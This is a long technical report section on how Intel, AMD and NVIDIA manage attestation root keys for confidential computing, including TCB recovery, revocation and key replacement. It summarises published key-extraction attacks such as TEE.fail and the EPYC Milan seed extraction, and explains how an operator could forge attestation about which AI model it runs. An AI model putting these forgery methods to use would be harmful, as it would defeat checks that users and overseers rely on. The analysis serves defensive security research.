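According to Asad and colleagues, users of AMD's protected virtual machines must trust without proof that AMD put no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, wrote firmware without exploitable faults, and distributes authentic certificates. They describe the effect as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

Outsiders have little chance of checking AMD's certificates as a whole. According to the IETF's *AMD key distribution service* page, the KDS returns information about a chip if the caller already knows its identifier, but it has no method for listing chips or certificates. Nobody outside the company can count the certificates or search for one that should not exist.

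### NVIDIA

NVIDIA manages its device certificates through NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS), which it describes as a public key infrastructure (PKI), the system of keys, certificates and rules behind a set of identities. The NDIS site offers root and intermediate certificates for download and has a page for reporting compromised keys.

The most detailed account of the certificate chain inside an NVIDIA GPU comes from researchers outside the company. Gu and colleagues extracted the chain from an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and the GPU derives the attestation key from a hierarchy of identities in the silicon. Outsiders have to reconstruct much of the design, and it is unclear which component signs the attestation reports. NVIDIA named one internal processor in a talk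 and a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the GPU's protected boundary.

NVIDIA's own documents are clearer about a different part of an AI system, the switch tray, which connects the GPUs in a rack. NVIDIA (2026), in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, describes four levels for the tray's TPM, the type of security chip that Sokolov emulated in his experiment:

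- Level 1 is the NVIDIA Identity Root CA. An internal service called ISS ORCA stores and manages it.
- Level 2 is an intermediate key for the type of device. NVIDIA keeps it at its headquarters, in a system called ISS DLM.
- Level 3 consists of intermediate keys for the manufacturing facilities, with several for each facility. These keys certify the devices directly.
- Level 4 is the attestation key inside the TPM, which signs the evidence.

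The facility keys let a factory certify thousands of devices while the two higher keys stay elsewhere, but they also give attackers more targets. Someone who stole one facility key could certify a fake device without access to the root key, although NVIDIA could then revoke the stolen key without affecting the other facilities. NVIDIA does not name the facilities or state who operates them. It calls the level 1 key a common root, which suggests that other products use it too, but it discusses key storage only in its description of the tray.

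The TPM in the tray has a second certificate chain. The TPM's manufacturer certifies the endorsement key, which is used to prove possession of the TPM. Attesting a rack can therefore depend on a company that the rack's buyer has never dealt with.

The TPM is one of five components in a GB200 switch tray that produce evidence. The other four are small security chips that measure the firmware of the tray's management controller, programmable logic, processor and network switch. NVIDIA anchors the certificates of all five in its own CA. Verifying a whole rack therefore takes many reports, most of them under NVIDIA's root.

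#### More than one NVIDIA root

NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists a root called the NVIDIA Platform Identity CA. Below it are five intermediates, one of which is a product intermediate for the switch trays labelled VR NVL. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives a separate root for reference values, which are stored in a standard file format called CoRIM. NVIDIA signs the CoRIM files through their own chain of three keys, so someone who stole a device identity root could certify false devices but could not sign false CoRIM files. This separation does not protect against NVIDIA itself, which holds all of these roots. Intel uses a single root for both its chips and the statements about their firmware.

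NVIDIA's products also differ in whether customers can add their own certificate chains. The small security chips in the switch tray accept only certificates under an NVIDIA root. BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, has spare slots for customers' certificate chains. According to NVIDIA, the upper three certificates of the card's built-in chain come with the software image, the fourth goes into write-protected memory during production, and the card generates the last two each time it starts. The card signs its measurements with the private key for the last certificate.

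### When the operator holds the root

The company that certifies an Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chip is usually not the company that runs it. Amazon does both for Nitro Enclaves. It designs the hardware, owns the machines and signs the evidence under its own root. That evidence is still useful when the dispute is between two of Amazon's customers. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, for example, a user wanted to know whether a developer's agent ran a safety filter, and Amazon was a third party. If the user's concern is Amazon itself, the evidence is only Amazon's word about its own machines.

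Google is in the same position with the machines that host its TPUs, the AI chips it designs and runs in its own data centres. Apple is also in this position with Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices, though it publishes additional records for outsiders to check.

Arm designs a protected mode, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), but does not supply its root. Other companies license CCA and build it into their chips, and the maker of each chip provides the keys and the root. A verifier therefore has to decide which chip makers to trust rather than trusting CCA as a whole, and the makers' practices may differ.

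### What the manufacturers publish about their roots

A careful owner creates a root key in a *key ceremony*, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses, and requires several people to be present whenever anyone uses the key. The table compares what Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have written about these practices and about the certificates below each root. "Not stated" means the manufacturer's documents on that chain, as described above, do not give the information, though it may exist elsewhere.

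| Root | Holder | Storage and ceremonies | Levels below | Certificate lifetime | Where to check status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX Root CA | Intel | Not stated | Intermediate key, PCK, attestation key | Root to the end of 2049, intermediates about 15 years, PCK about 7 years | Revocation lists from the root and both intermediates |
| AMD Root Key, one per product line | AMD | HSMs for the certificate service; root storage and ceremonies not stated | ASK and VCEK, or ASVK and VLEK | Root and intermediates 25 years, VCEK and VLEK 7 years | Revocation lists for each product from the KDS |
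| NVIDIA Identity Root CA | NVIDIA | Root in ISS ORCA, level 2 at headquarters; ceremonies not stated | Device type, facility and device keys | Not stated | NVIDIA's online status service |
| NVIDIA Platform Identity CA | NVIDIA | Not stated | Two levels of intermediates, then the device | Not stated | Not stated |

The storage column has the least detail. AMD and NVIDIA name the type of equipment or the department, but an outsider cannot tell from this how many employees it takes to use a root key, who witnessed its creation or whether an auditor has looked at the arrangement. NVIDIA's NDIS site has a section for certificate policies, where PKI operators normally set out such rules.

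These certificate lifetimes offer less protection than they seem to. AMD's chip certificates last seven years, but each request produces a new one with a new seven-year period, so an old chip can always get a valid certificate as long as AMD keeps issuing them. *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (Intel, 2026) includes a sample result in which an NVIDIA GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, the conventional way to show that a certificate has no expiry date. The certificates for that GPU's reference values expire in 2027.

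If a certificate doesn't expire in practice, a verifier relies on status checks to detect that it has become unsafe. Intel and AMD publish revocation lists, which a verifier downloads and searches. NVIDIA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the verifier sends a query about a particular certificate and receives a signed response. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day.

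AMD's revocation list can identify an intermediate key but not an individual chip. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so an entry for that number would not distinguish one chip from the others below the same intermediate. To reject a particular chip, a verifier has to check the chip identifier instead.

### The services around the root

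Besides the root key, a verifier needs current certificates, status information, reference values and verification software. The manufacturers offer all of these, and it matters which items a customer can replace.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three attestation services. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a verifier that checks a GPU's evidence and returns a signed result. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the reference values, and the OCSP service reports whether a certificate is still valid. When NRAS is used, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier.

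Intel Trust Authority is Intel's verifier service. It can check a TDX machine together with up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. The procedure shows how many calls one result can involve:

1. Client software in the trust domain requests a quote for the CPU side and asks NVIDIA's driver for evidence from each GPU.
2. The client combines the two sets of evidence and sends them to Intel Trust Authority.
3. Intel Trust Authority verifies the TDX quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
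4. NRAS compares the evidence with reference values from the RIM service and returns a signed result.
5. Intel Trust Authority checks the signature on NVIDIA's result and places it in its own signed result, which the relying party receives.

If NRAS is down, Intel Trust Authority issues no result, even if nothing is wrong with the CPU. Intel recommends that customers build in retries, because a long delay can also make the nonce expire.

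Intel calls this composite attestation because one result contains the findings of two verifiers. This is weaker than the binding between CPU and GPU described in the previous section. The client collects the two sets of evidence independently, and Intel's architecture allows the GPU to be in a different server, so the combined result does not by itself prove that the CPU sends its data to the GPU that passed verification.

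*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a closer link, in which software on the machine puts a signed report on all attached GPUs in the user data field of the TDX quote, so the quote's signature also covers the report. The field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it must carry a hash of the report.

The system in that paper also shows how far decentralisation can go with these chips. Many independent validators collect and relay the evidence, so no single company runs the network. But the validators still have the evidence verified through Intel and NVIDIA before a machine receives the key to its encrypted disk.

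### Which services can a verifier replace?

A customer can run the check on its own computers, because this requires only public keys and software. Only the manufacturer has the keys needed to produce the signed data used in the check, but the customer can store copies of that data.

For the CPU, Intel provides a design for a local caching service that stores certificates and other data Intel has generated and signed, so machines fetch them from the cache instead of from Intel. Someone still has to fill the cache, and Intel requires registration and an access key for requests that return PCK certificates. Its other interfaces are open to anyone.

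NVIDIA offers a verifier that does the comparison for the GPU locally, but it still contacts the RIM and OCSP services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. The local option in Intel Trust Authority replaces the call to NRAS but also gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An organisation that needs to work offline can ask for Trust Outpost, which stores RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

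For a TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs, the dependencies are as follows.

| What the verifier needs | Who supplies it | What can happen locally |
|---|---|---|
| PCK certificate, revocation lists and TCB data | Intel | Storage of signed copies |
| Check of the TDX quote | Intel Trust Authority or the customer | The whole check |
| Reference value for the customer's own software | The customer | Everything |
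| Check of the GPU's evidence | NRAS or a local verifier | The whole check |
| Reference values for GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA's RIM service | Storage of signed copies |
| Status of NVIDIA's certificates | NVIDIA's OCSP service | Storage for as long as an answer is valid |
| Final decision | The relying party | Everything |

A customer with its own verifier therefore does not need Intel Trust Authority or NRAS, but it still needs Intel's certificates and NVIDIA's reference values. Its copies of these can become outdated, and as the first section described, a genuine signature on an outdated statement can make vulnerable firmware look acceptable. NVIDIA's RIM service does not specify how long clients may keep a copy, according to the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* page, so each client has to choose a period.

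NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's own remote verifier. A remote check has an advantage over NVIDIA's local verifier, which collects and evaluates the evidence on the machine being examined. Someone elsewhere can trust the local result only after attesting the software that produced it. But a customer can also avoid this problem by running a verifier on a separate computer it controls, without leaving the decision to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's service is therefore the most secure option only for customers who already trust NVIDIA to evaluate the evidence.

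Default settings may matter more than what is technically possible. Trustee is a program that customers run to check evidence and release secrets, such as the key for an encrypted model. NVIDIA's instructions for protected containers tell customers to set up Trustee in an environment they trust, and the standard configuration sends the GPU evidence to NRAS. A company that follows the instructions runs its own verifier for the CPU and relies on NVIDIA's for the GPU.

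Users without an enterprise licence may use NVIDIA's services and attestation software only to develop a confidential computing service. A company must buy a commercial licence before it includes the software in a service it sells.

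## How are chip keys replaced after a patch, and what happens when one leaks?

A manufacturer's certificate authenticates a chip key, but the firmware that handles the key may have flaws. An attacker who exploits a flaw to copy the key can sign false evidence on any computer, even one without a TEE. A patch fixes the firmware, but the attacker still has the copy, so the machine also needs a new key and verifiers need a way to reject the old one.

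### AMD's first chip key

In SEV, AMD's first design for protected virtual machines, each chip had a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The chip derived it from a secret in its fuses, microscopic links that the manufacturer burns to store data permanently. The CEK was the same regardless of firmware version. The version was only a number in the signed data, so anyone who had the key could sign data with any version number.

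Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the CEKs of three AMD EPYC server processors. They used altered firmware, which they could load because of flaws in the security processor's start-up checks. AMD could correct such flaws, but a cloud operator could still reinstall the old firmware, copy the key and then claim to be running the newest version. An honest operator's patch therefore gave customers little assurance, because they could not tell whether the operator had done this.

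The researchers concluded that the first EPYC generation, code-named Naples, could not protect virtual machines. It had no protection against old firmware and its CEK never expired, which made the attacks worse. The researchers proposed a redesign that would let customers require a particular firmware version.

### One key for each firmware version

AMD changed the design with SEV-SNP, which first appeared in the Milan processors. The chip now signs with the VCEK, a key that depends on both the chip and its firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reconstructs how Milan derives this key.

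The fuses contain a 256-bit root seed. The first code to run, the read-only BootROM, reads the seed, hashes it repeatedly and gives only the result to the firmware. It then locks the seed against reading until the next power cycle. The lower the firmware's security version number (SVN), the more times the BootROM hashes the seed. Nobody has a practical way to reverse a hash, so firmware can compute the values for older versions but not for newer ones.

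A chip with only four versions shows how this works. H is the hash function and T3 is the root seed:

T2 = H(T3), T1 = H(T2), T0 = H(T1)

| Firmware SVN | Value it receives | Values it can compute | Values out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | T3, the seed | T2, T1, T0 | none |
| 2 | T2 | T1, T0 | T3 |
| 1 | T1 | T0 | T3, T2 |
| 0 | T0 | none | T3, T2, T1 |

Suppose version 1 has a flaw and an attacker copies T1. Hashing T1 gives T0, so the attacker has the keys for versions 0 and 1. AMD then releases version 2. When the chip starts with the new firmware, the BootROM supplies T2, and the chip derives a new signing key from it. To compute that key, the attacker would need to find an input whose hash is T1. Reinstalling version 1 would not expose T2, because the BootROM would again supply T1.

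The attacker can still sign reports as version 1, and AMD's certificate for that version remains valid for years. These reports fail only when the verifier's owner raises the minimum SVN to 2.

On a Milan chip, SVNs run from 0 to 255. For an SVN of 12, the chip applies the hash 243 times (255 − 12). The bootloader, the security processor's main firmware and the CPU's microcode each have their own SVN. The value for one component is the starting point for the next, and one additional hash with a string of zeros keeps their chains separate. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) analysed the firmware in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* and found that a standard key derivation function turns the final value into the signing key. Raising any of the three SVNs therefore produces a new key.

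AMD intended newer firmware to be able to compute older keys, so that an updated machine can still attest at an earlier version. But firmware with the highest possible SVN (the top row of the table) receives the seed itself, and anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD has not released. This is a weakness because the scheme depends on keeping the seed inside the BootROM.

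### Intel's TCB recovery

Intel calls its process *TCB recovery*. According to Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Intel fixes a vulnerable component and raises its SVN. If the problem is serious enough, Intel starts a TCB recovery so that attestation reveals which machines still have the old version. The process takes four steps:

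1. The operator installs the fix. A running machine can accept some updates, but others require new start-up firmware from the server's maker and a restart.
2. Intel's certification service issues a certificate for the machine's new provisioning certification key (PCK), which changes with the TCB version.
3. Intel publishes new signed TCB data that sets out which SVNs now count as current.
4. The verifier compares the machine's SVNs with that data and assigns the machine a status.

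Intel makes the new data available at two different times. A verifier that requests "early" data gets it on the day Intel discloses the vulnerabilities. A verifier that requests "standard" data, or does not specify, gets it 12 months later. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the dates for the latest three recoveries:

| TCB recovery | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
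| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The same quote can therefore get different results from two verifiers on the same day. In October 2026, a verifier using the early data requires the fixes from recovery 21, while one using the default setting requires only those from recovery 20. Intel has strongly encouraged customers to understand this difference.

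In 2025, Swidowski's team at Google reviewed TDX with Intel and found a vulnerability that let a hypervisor take complete control of a protected virtual machine. Four other vulnerabilities could leak confidential memory of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages these virtual machines. Intel fixed all five in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, and its table for recovery 21 requires the same versions. A verifier with the default setting can apparently keep accepting machines without these fixes as up to date until February 2027, a year after the report made the flaws public. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers.

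#### Status levels and grace periods

A machine can fall short of full marks for several reasons, and Intel distinguishes them in the status:

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the required updates and no setting that Intel flags |
| ConfigurationNeeded | A setting may weaken protection, such as hyper-threading, which lets one core run two tasks at once |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Software in the enclave needs its own protection against a known flaw |
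| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a required update |

Intel also has combined statuses for machines with more than one problem. For SWHardeningNeeded, Intel's data cannot show whether the software has the protection, so the verifier must rely on its own assessment of the software that the measurement identifies.

Intel's reason for delaying enforcement is that a relying party might have to refuse service to a large share of its users if every unpatched machine became OutOfDate immediately. Intel says that a status other than UpToDate is relatively common after a recent recovery, and that relying parties may need to accept an outdated machine within defined limits. Li and colleagues had to do this with their rented TDX machine.

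Operators can also create a grace period themselves. In the procedure Intel describes, the operator downloads the current verification data the day before the new data appears, installs the patches, obtains new PCK certificates and only then downloads the new data. The grace period can last until the stored data expires, and it applies to every workload that uses the same store. This suits an operator that wants to keep its own services running, but a relying party that does not trust the operator should get the early data from Intel and set its own deadline.

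Intel controls the TCB data, so its mistakes reach every verifier that uses that data. In the Intel forum post *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel told customers that during recovery 19, Intel's service required a start-up firmware update from some machines when a lighter microcode update should have been enough. The error affected only verifiers that used the early data. A separate fault in Intel's verification library left some security advisories off the list attached to a result, though the status was correct.

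A processor can also lose its positive attestation status without anyone finding a flaw in it. Intel stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities when its servicing lifetime ends. From the next TCB recovery onward, that processor cannot receive UpToDate or any other positive result.

### Revocation lists and online status checks

TCB recovery lowers the status of all machines that lack a patch. Revocation is more selective because it withdraws one certificate and any below it. A verifier with a stored revocation list can check many machines without contacting the issuer again, but it misses new entries until it downloads the next list.

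NVIDIA's OCSP service reports a certificate as good, revoked or unknown, but a stored response can become outdated. Suppose a verifier stores a response at 9:00 on Monday that is valid for one day, and NVIDIA revokes the certificate at 10:00. If the verifier relies on the stored response, it can accept the revoked certificate until 9:00 on Tuesday.

The verifier's owner has to decide in advance what happens if the stored response has expired and the revocation service is unreachable. Refusing every machine is the safe choice for secrets, but a fault at NVIDIA or on the network then stops the whole AI service. Accepting machines without a current response keeps it running, but lets an attacker with a revoked key get through by blocking the connection. A compromise is to accept an expired response for a few more hours, which limits how long a revoked key can still work.

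The right choice depends on what the relying party would lose and where the verifier runs. A company that releases the key to its model's weights can usually wait an hour, but it cannot take the weights back once they leak. NVIDIA's local verifier runs on the machine it is checking, so the machine's operator can easily cut it off from the OCSP service.

### Four attacks on chip keys and protected memory

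In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that exposed chip keys or the secrets behind them. Three of the attacks use an *interposer*, a device placed between the processor and its memory modules. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access and an interposer that reads DDR4 memory | Intel SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
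| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access and a low-cost interposer that redirects access to DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX memory, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, but a protection exists on some newer processors |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and DDR5 equipment for under $1,000 | PCK of a fully updated Intel machine, and other signing keys from AMD-protected virtual machines | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no mitigations planned |
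| EPYC Milan seed extraction, 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD's root seed for that chip | AMD: no action necessary |

The first three attacks exploit servers' deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers so that it could protect a terabyte of memory. SGX on client computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes.

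Intel recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models for added protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but does not claim that the mode stops an interposer that only reads. AMD's processors now check for redirected memory when they start, but Battering RAM evades such checks by redirecting memory later, according to Shen and Qin.

#### TEE.fail

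Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for watching a server's memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using simple soldering tools. They extracted the PCK from an Intel machine whose status was UpToDate, meaning it had every update Intel required.

That key let them approve attestation keys of their own and sign quotes for trust domains that did not exist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. One forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. That status describes only firmware versions, and the stolen key let the attacker state any version or measurement.

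On AMD's newest processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's VCEK. AMD's security processor signs reports inside the chip, whereas the Intel enclave that uses the PCK runs in ordinary memory, where an interposer can observe it. On Intel machines, TEE.fail therefore broke attestation itself as well as exposing the secrets of software.

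#### The effect on NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues passed attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They combined their forged TDX evidence with genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer, and the AI workload then ran without any TEE protection. They tested the attack on two applications built on dstack, a system for running containers in TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model.

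Composite attestation relies on the software in the CPU's TEE to report correctly which GPU it is using. If an attacker can forge the CPU's measurements, there is no longer a trustworthy link between the CPU's report and the GPU's.

NVIDIA cannot fix this by revoking the GPU's certificate. The GPU is genuine, its key has not leaked and its evidence is accurate, so NVIDIA correctly reports its status as "good" to a verifier that checks. A server can pass GPU attestation and still be unsafe because of a key that a different manufacturer certified.

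#### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin combined two flaws. The first, MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on the security processor with very old firmware. AMD's versioned scheme limited the damage because the BootROM supplied only the value for the lowest SVN. The second, BadFuse, was a gap in the protection of the fuses that gave them the root seed. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that did not exist yet.

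*One Glitch to Rule Them All* reached a similar result in 2021 by disturbing the processor's voltage, but that attack requires physical access to the machine. The new attack needs only control of the host's software and firmware storage. SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker with that control, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not apply.

On 29 April 2026, AMD replied that BadFuse required no action because an attacker first had to use MilanLaunchy, which relied on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and states that it does not work on current firmware.

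That answer is correct for a machine that always runs current firmware, but a remote verifier cannot know whether a machine has always done so. Milan's security processor still accepts the old bootloader. A dishonest operator can install it, extract the seed, return to current firmware and sign reports that look the same as those from a machine that has never run the old bootloader. Buhren and colleagues found this problem with the CEK in 2019, and the versioned key was supposed to solve it.

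Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. Later EPYC generations also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the first step. They consider the first flaw permanent on Milan because nobody can change the BootROM after manufacture.

The damage may also extend beyond the attacked chip, because the VCEK protects a cloud provider's shared VLEK while it is being delivered to each machine. Someone with one chip's seed might therefore be able to recover the shared key, though Shen and Qin do not demonstrate this.

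### What a new key can repair

A manufacturer's ability to repair a leak depends on which secret leaked. A leaked PCK can in principle be replaced, because the machine gets a different one with the next TCB recovery, and Intel can revoke the old certificate. But Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, so anyone who still has the machine and the interposer could extract the new key too.

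A leaked root seed is worse, because all of the chip's present and future VCEKs are derived from it. New firmware with a higher SVN gives the chip a new key, but the attacker can compute that key just as quickly. A new root certificate does not help either, because it would have to certify the existing chips again, and the attacked chip is genuine. The seed is burned into the chip's fuses, so AMD can only stop certifying the chip, and verifiers can only reject its identifier. AMD could instead revoke the intermediate key for all Milan processors, but honest customers would then lose attestation too.

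Manufacturers also use some secrets that many chips share. The key that protects firmware on Milan, for example, is identical on every Milan processor, so an attacker needs to extract it only once. A similar concern arose on 31 March, when a researcher affiliated with the company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Gemini Lake, one of Intel's low-power platforms. Intel (2026) replied that the work appeared to extend earlier research and relied on outdated, misconfigured machines and old vulnerabilities. This may reassure owners of current machines, but it is less reassuring for any secret those machines share with older ones, because an attacker can choose which machine to open.

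All of these remedies require someone to know about the leak. A copied key leaves no trace in the evidence it signs. The researchers who extracted these keys told the manufacturers, but a criminal or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet, and the certificate would then stay valid and off every revocation list. Someone may even have stolen the key before the current owner bought the chip, for example if the chip was second-hand.

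One unnoticed leak can also affect many services. A typical verifier accepts any genuine chip with the right measurements, so an attacker with the key from a single processor can fake attestations for any number of machines that don't exist. Verifiers can limit this by accepting only chips on a list. They could also watch for one chip identifier appearing in several places at once, but a careful attacker would avoid that pattern.

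### Are physical attacks outside the threat model?

Intel and AMD both say their products were never meant to stop these attacks. Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It refers to a 2021 paper in which it warned that its server memory encryption offers only limited protection against people with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the newer attack does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for the same reason.

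The argument has some force, because both companies published the limit before the attacks appeared, and an attacker who can attach equipment to a running server has already got past a data centre's guards and locked doors. Customers of a large cloud may reasonably worry more about a hacked hypervisor or a corrupt administrator working remotely. Asad and colleagues see the attacks as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

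Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs so that users do not have to trust the operator. Anyone can join some blockchain networks with a machine at home by presenting a valid attestation. BuilderNet, one of the systems they attacked, processes transactions worth millions of dollars a month. A malicious BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

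Some providers have also promised their customers more than the chip makers do. A press report republished by Wombatech (2025) counted more than a dozen organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about physical attacks. It quotes Moore, a veteran security specialist, who was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack on the security processor. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but issued fixes for it anyway, beginning in November 2025. On Milan, the fix did not raise the bootloader's security version number (SVN), so a verifier can require the fix only by checking a separate flag in the attestation report.

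Whether excluding physical attacks matters depends on who has the machine and who is being examined. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the developer being examined could not have attached an interposer without help from Amazon, which owned the hardware. In such a case the exclusion matters little to the user, as long as the user trusts Amazon to keep others away from its servers.

When a company has to prove which AI model it runs on its own servers, the party with a motive to cheat also has physical access to the hardware. An interposer costs under $1,000, far less than a server with eight modern GPUs. The company would not have to attack that server, because it could extract a PCK from any suitable Intel machine and use it to sign evidence for all the others. Attestation would still protect against outside hackers and ordinary mistakes, but it would not be strong evidence that the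 company is running the model it claims.

Intel recommends that relying parties find out how well a machine is physically protected, and that owners show which machines they control by identifying the machines' platform certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. A chip cannot prove that its own surroundings are secure, because anyone who has stolen its key can sign a false statement about them. Someone other than the operator therefore has to confirm where the machine is and who can open it. An approved list does not help if someone extracted a processor's key before the processor reached the guarded site.

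## How is a manufacturer root itself replaced?

To replace its root key, a manufacturer has to get everyone who runs a verifier to store a different key, because no higher key certifies the root. A chip can get a new key without any change at the verifier, because the manufacturer certifies that key under the same root.

The manufacturer may not know who these people are. Anyone can download a root certificate and build it into a program, which can stay in use long after its author stops maintaining it. If the program pins the old root to guard against false ones, it will also reject the manufacturer's new root. Some pins are stricter than they need to be. NVIDIA lists a SHA-256 hash of each root and intermediate certificate on its NDIS site. A verifier that pins one of these hashes would reject even a renewed certificate for the same key, because the new expiry date changes the hash. A hash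 of the public key alone would still match.

Chips already in use have certificates under the old root. AMD creates chip certificates on request, so it could in principle certify existing chips under a new root without modifying them, and Intel's certification service could do the same. Devices that carry their own certificates are harder to move to a new root. On NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card, the fourth certificate in the chain is in write-protected memory. NVIDIA could ship a software image in which a new root certifies the existing keys below it, but it could not replace the third key this way, because the fourth certificate is signed with that key.

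Many chips also store a hash of the key that signs their firmware, in fuses that no update can change. The start-up code refuses firmware signed with any other key. This key is separate from the attestation root, but someone who stole it could load firmware that reads the chip's secrets. Some designs store hashes of several keys in the fuses and let the manufacturer disable the keys one at a time, so the signing key can be replaced a few times over the chip's life.

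### The steps of a planned replacement

With enough time and a safe old key, an owner can replace a root in six steps:

1. Generate. The owner creates the new key pair inside an HSM, ideally in a witnessed ceremony, and stores a backup at another site.
2. Publish. It releases the new root certificate, and software authors add it to their verifiers beside the old one.
3. Overlap. For months or years, verifiers accept both roots while new certificates still come from the old one.
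4. Cross-sign. The old root signs a certificate for the new root's public key, so a verifier that knows only the old root can still follow a chain to it.
5. Switch issuance. The manufacturer starts to certify devices under the new root.
6. Retire. Verifiers delete the old root, and the owner destroys its private key.

Suppose a manufacturer replaces root R1 with R2. Old chips have certificates from an intermediate key I1, which R1 certified, and new chips have certificates from I2, which R2 certified. The result of an attestation depends on which roots the verifier has stored and which certificates the machine sends.

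| What the machine sends | Verifier with R1 only | Verifier with both | Verifier with R2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip, chain to R1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| New chip, chain to R2 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| New chip, plus a certificate for R2 signed by R1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Old chip, plus a certificate for I1 signed by R2 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The extra certificates in the last two rows keep everything working, but they don't complete the replacement. A verifier that has only R1 installed still relies on it, so anyone who later steals R1's private key can still make that verifier accept forged attestations.

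Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, needed cross-signing to support old Android phones. According to the device management company Esper, Android kept its trusted roots in a read-only part of the system that only a firmware update could change. Many phones never got the update, but they accepted Let's Encrypt's new root because an older authority they already trusted had signed a certificate for it.

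Limits that a manufacturer set years earlier can make its root harder to replace. Intel's root allows only one level of intermediate keys beneath it. If it cross-signed a new root, the new root would count as one level and the new root's intermediate key as a second, so a verifier that enforces the limit would reject the chain. Intel could avoid this by having both roots certify the same intermediate key directly.

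### When the old key cannot vouch for the new one

After a root key is stolen, its signature on a new root no longer proves that the new root came from the manufacturer, because the thief can also sign a root with that key. Verifiers might receive two announcements with equally valid signatures.

The manufacturer then needs a way to distribute the new root that does not depend on the stolen key. It can publish the new root's hash in several places, contact large cloud companies directly, and ask developers of operating systems and verification software to include the new root in updates signed with their own keys. These updates must also delete the old root. Until a verifier installs one, it will accept any fake chip that the thief certifies with the stolen key.

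The manufacturer also has to certify its existing chips again. It can't use their old certificates to tell which chips are real, because the thief can produce such certificates too. It needs a factory record of genuine chip keys, stored where the thief could not have added to it. AMD's key service must already have some data of this kind.

The theft of a root also weakens old evidence. Schnabl and colleagues publish safety test results in a transparency log to convince people who read them later. If someone steals the root, those readers can no longer tell from the signature whether a result is genuine. The log can help if it proves that an entry existed before the theft, which requires knowing when the theft happened.

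Losing a root key does less harm than having it stolen. If the HSMs that hold the only copies fail, the failure doesn't let anyone forge certificates, and existing ones remain valid. But the owner can't certify new intermediate keys or sign new revocation lists. Intel's root signs a revocation list, so a verifier that requires a current list would start rejecting Intel machines once the last one expired.

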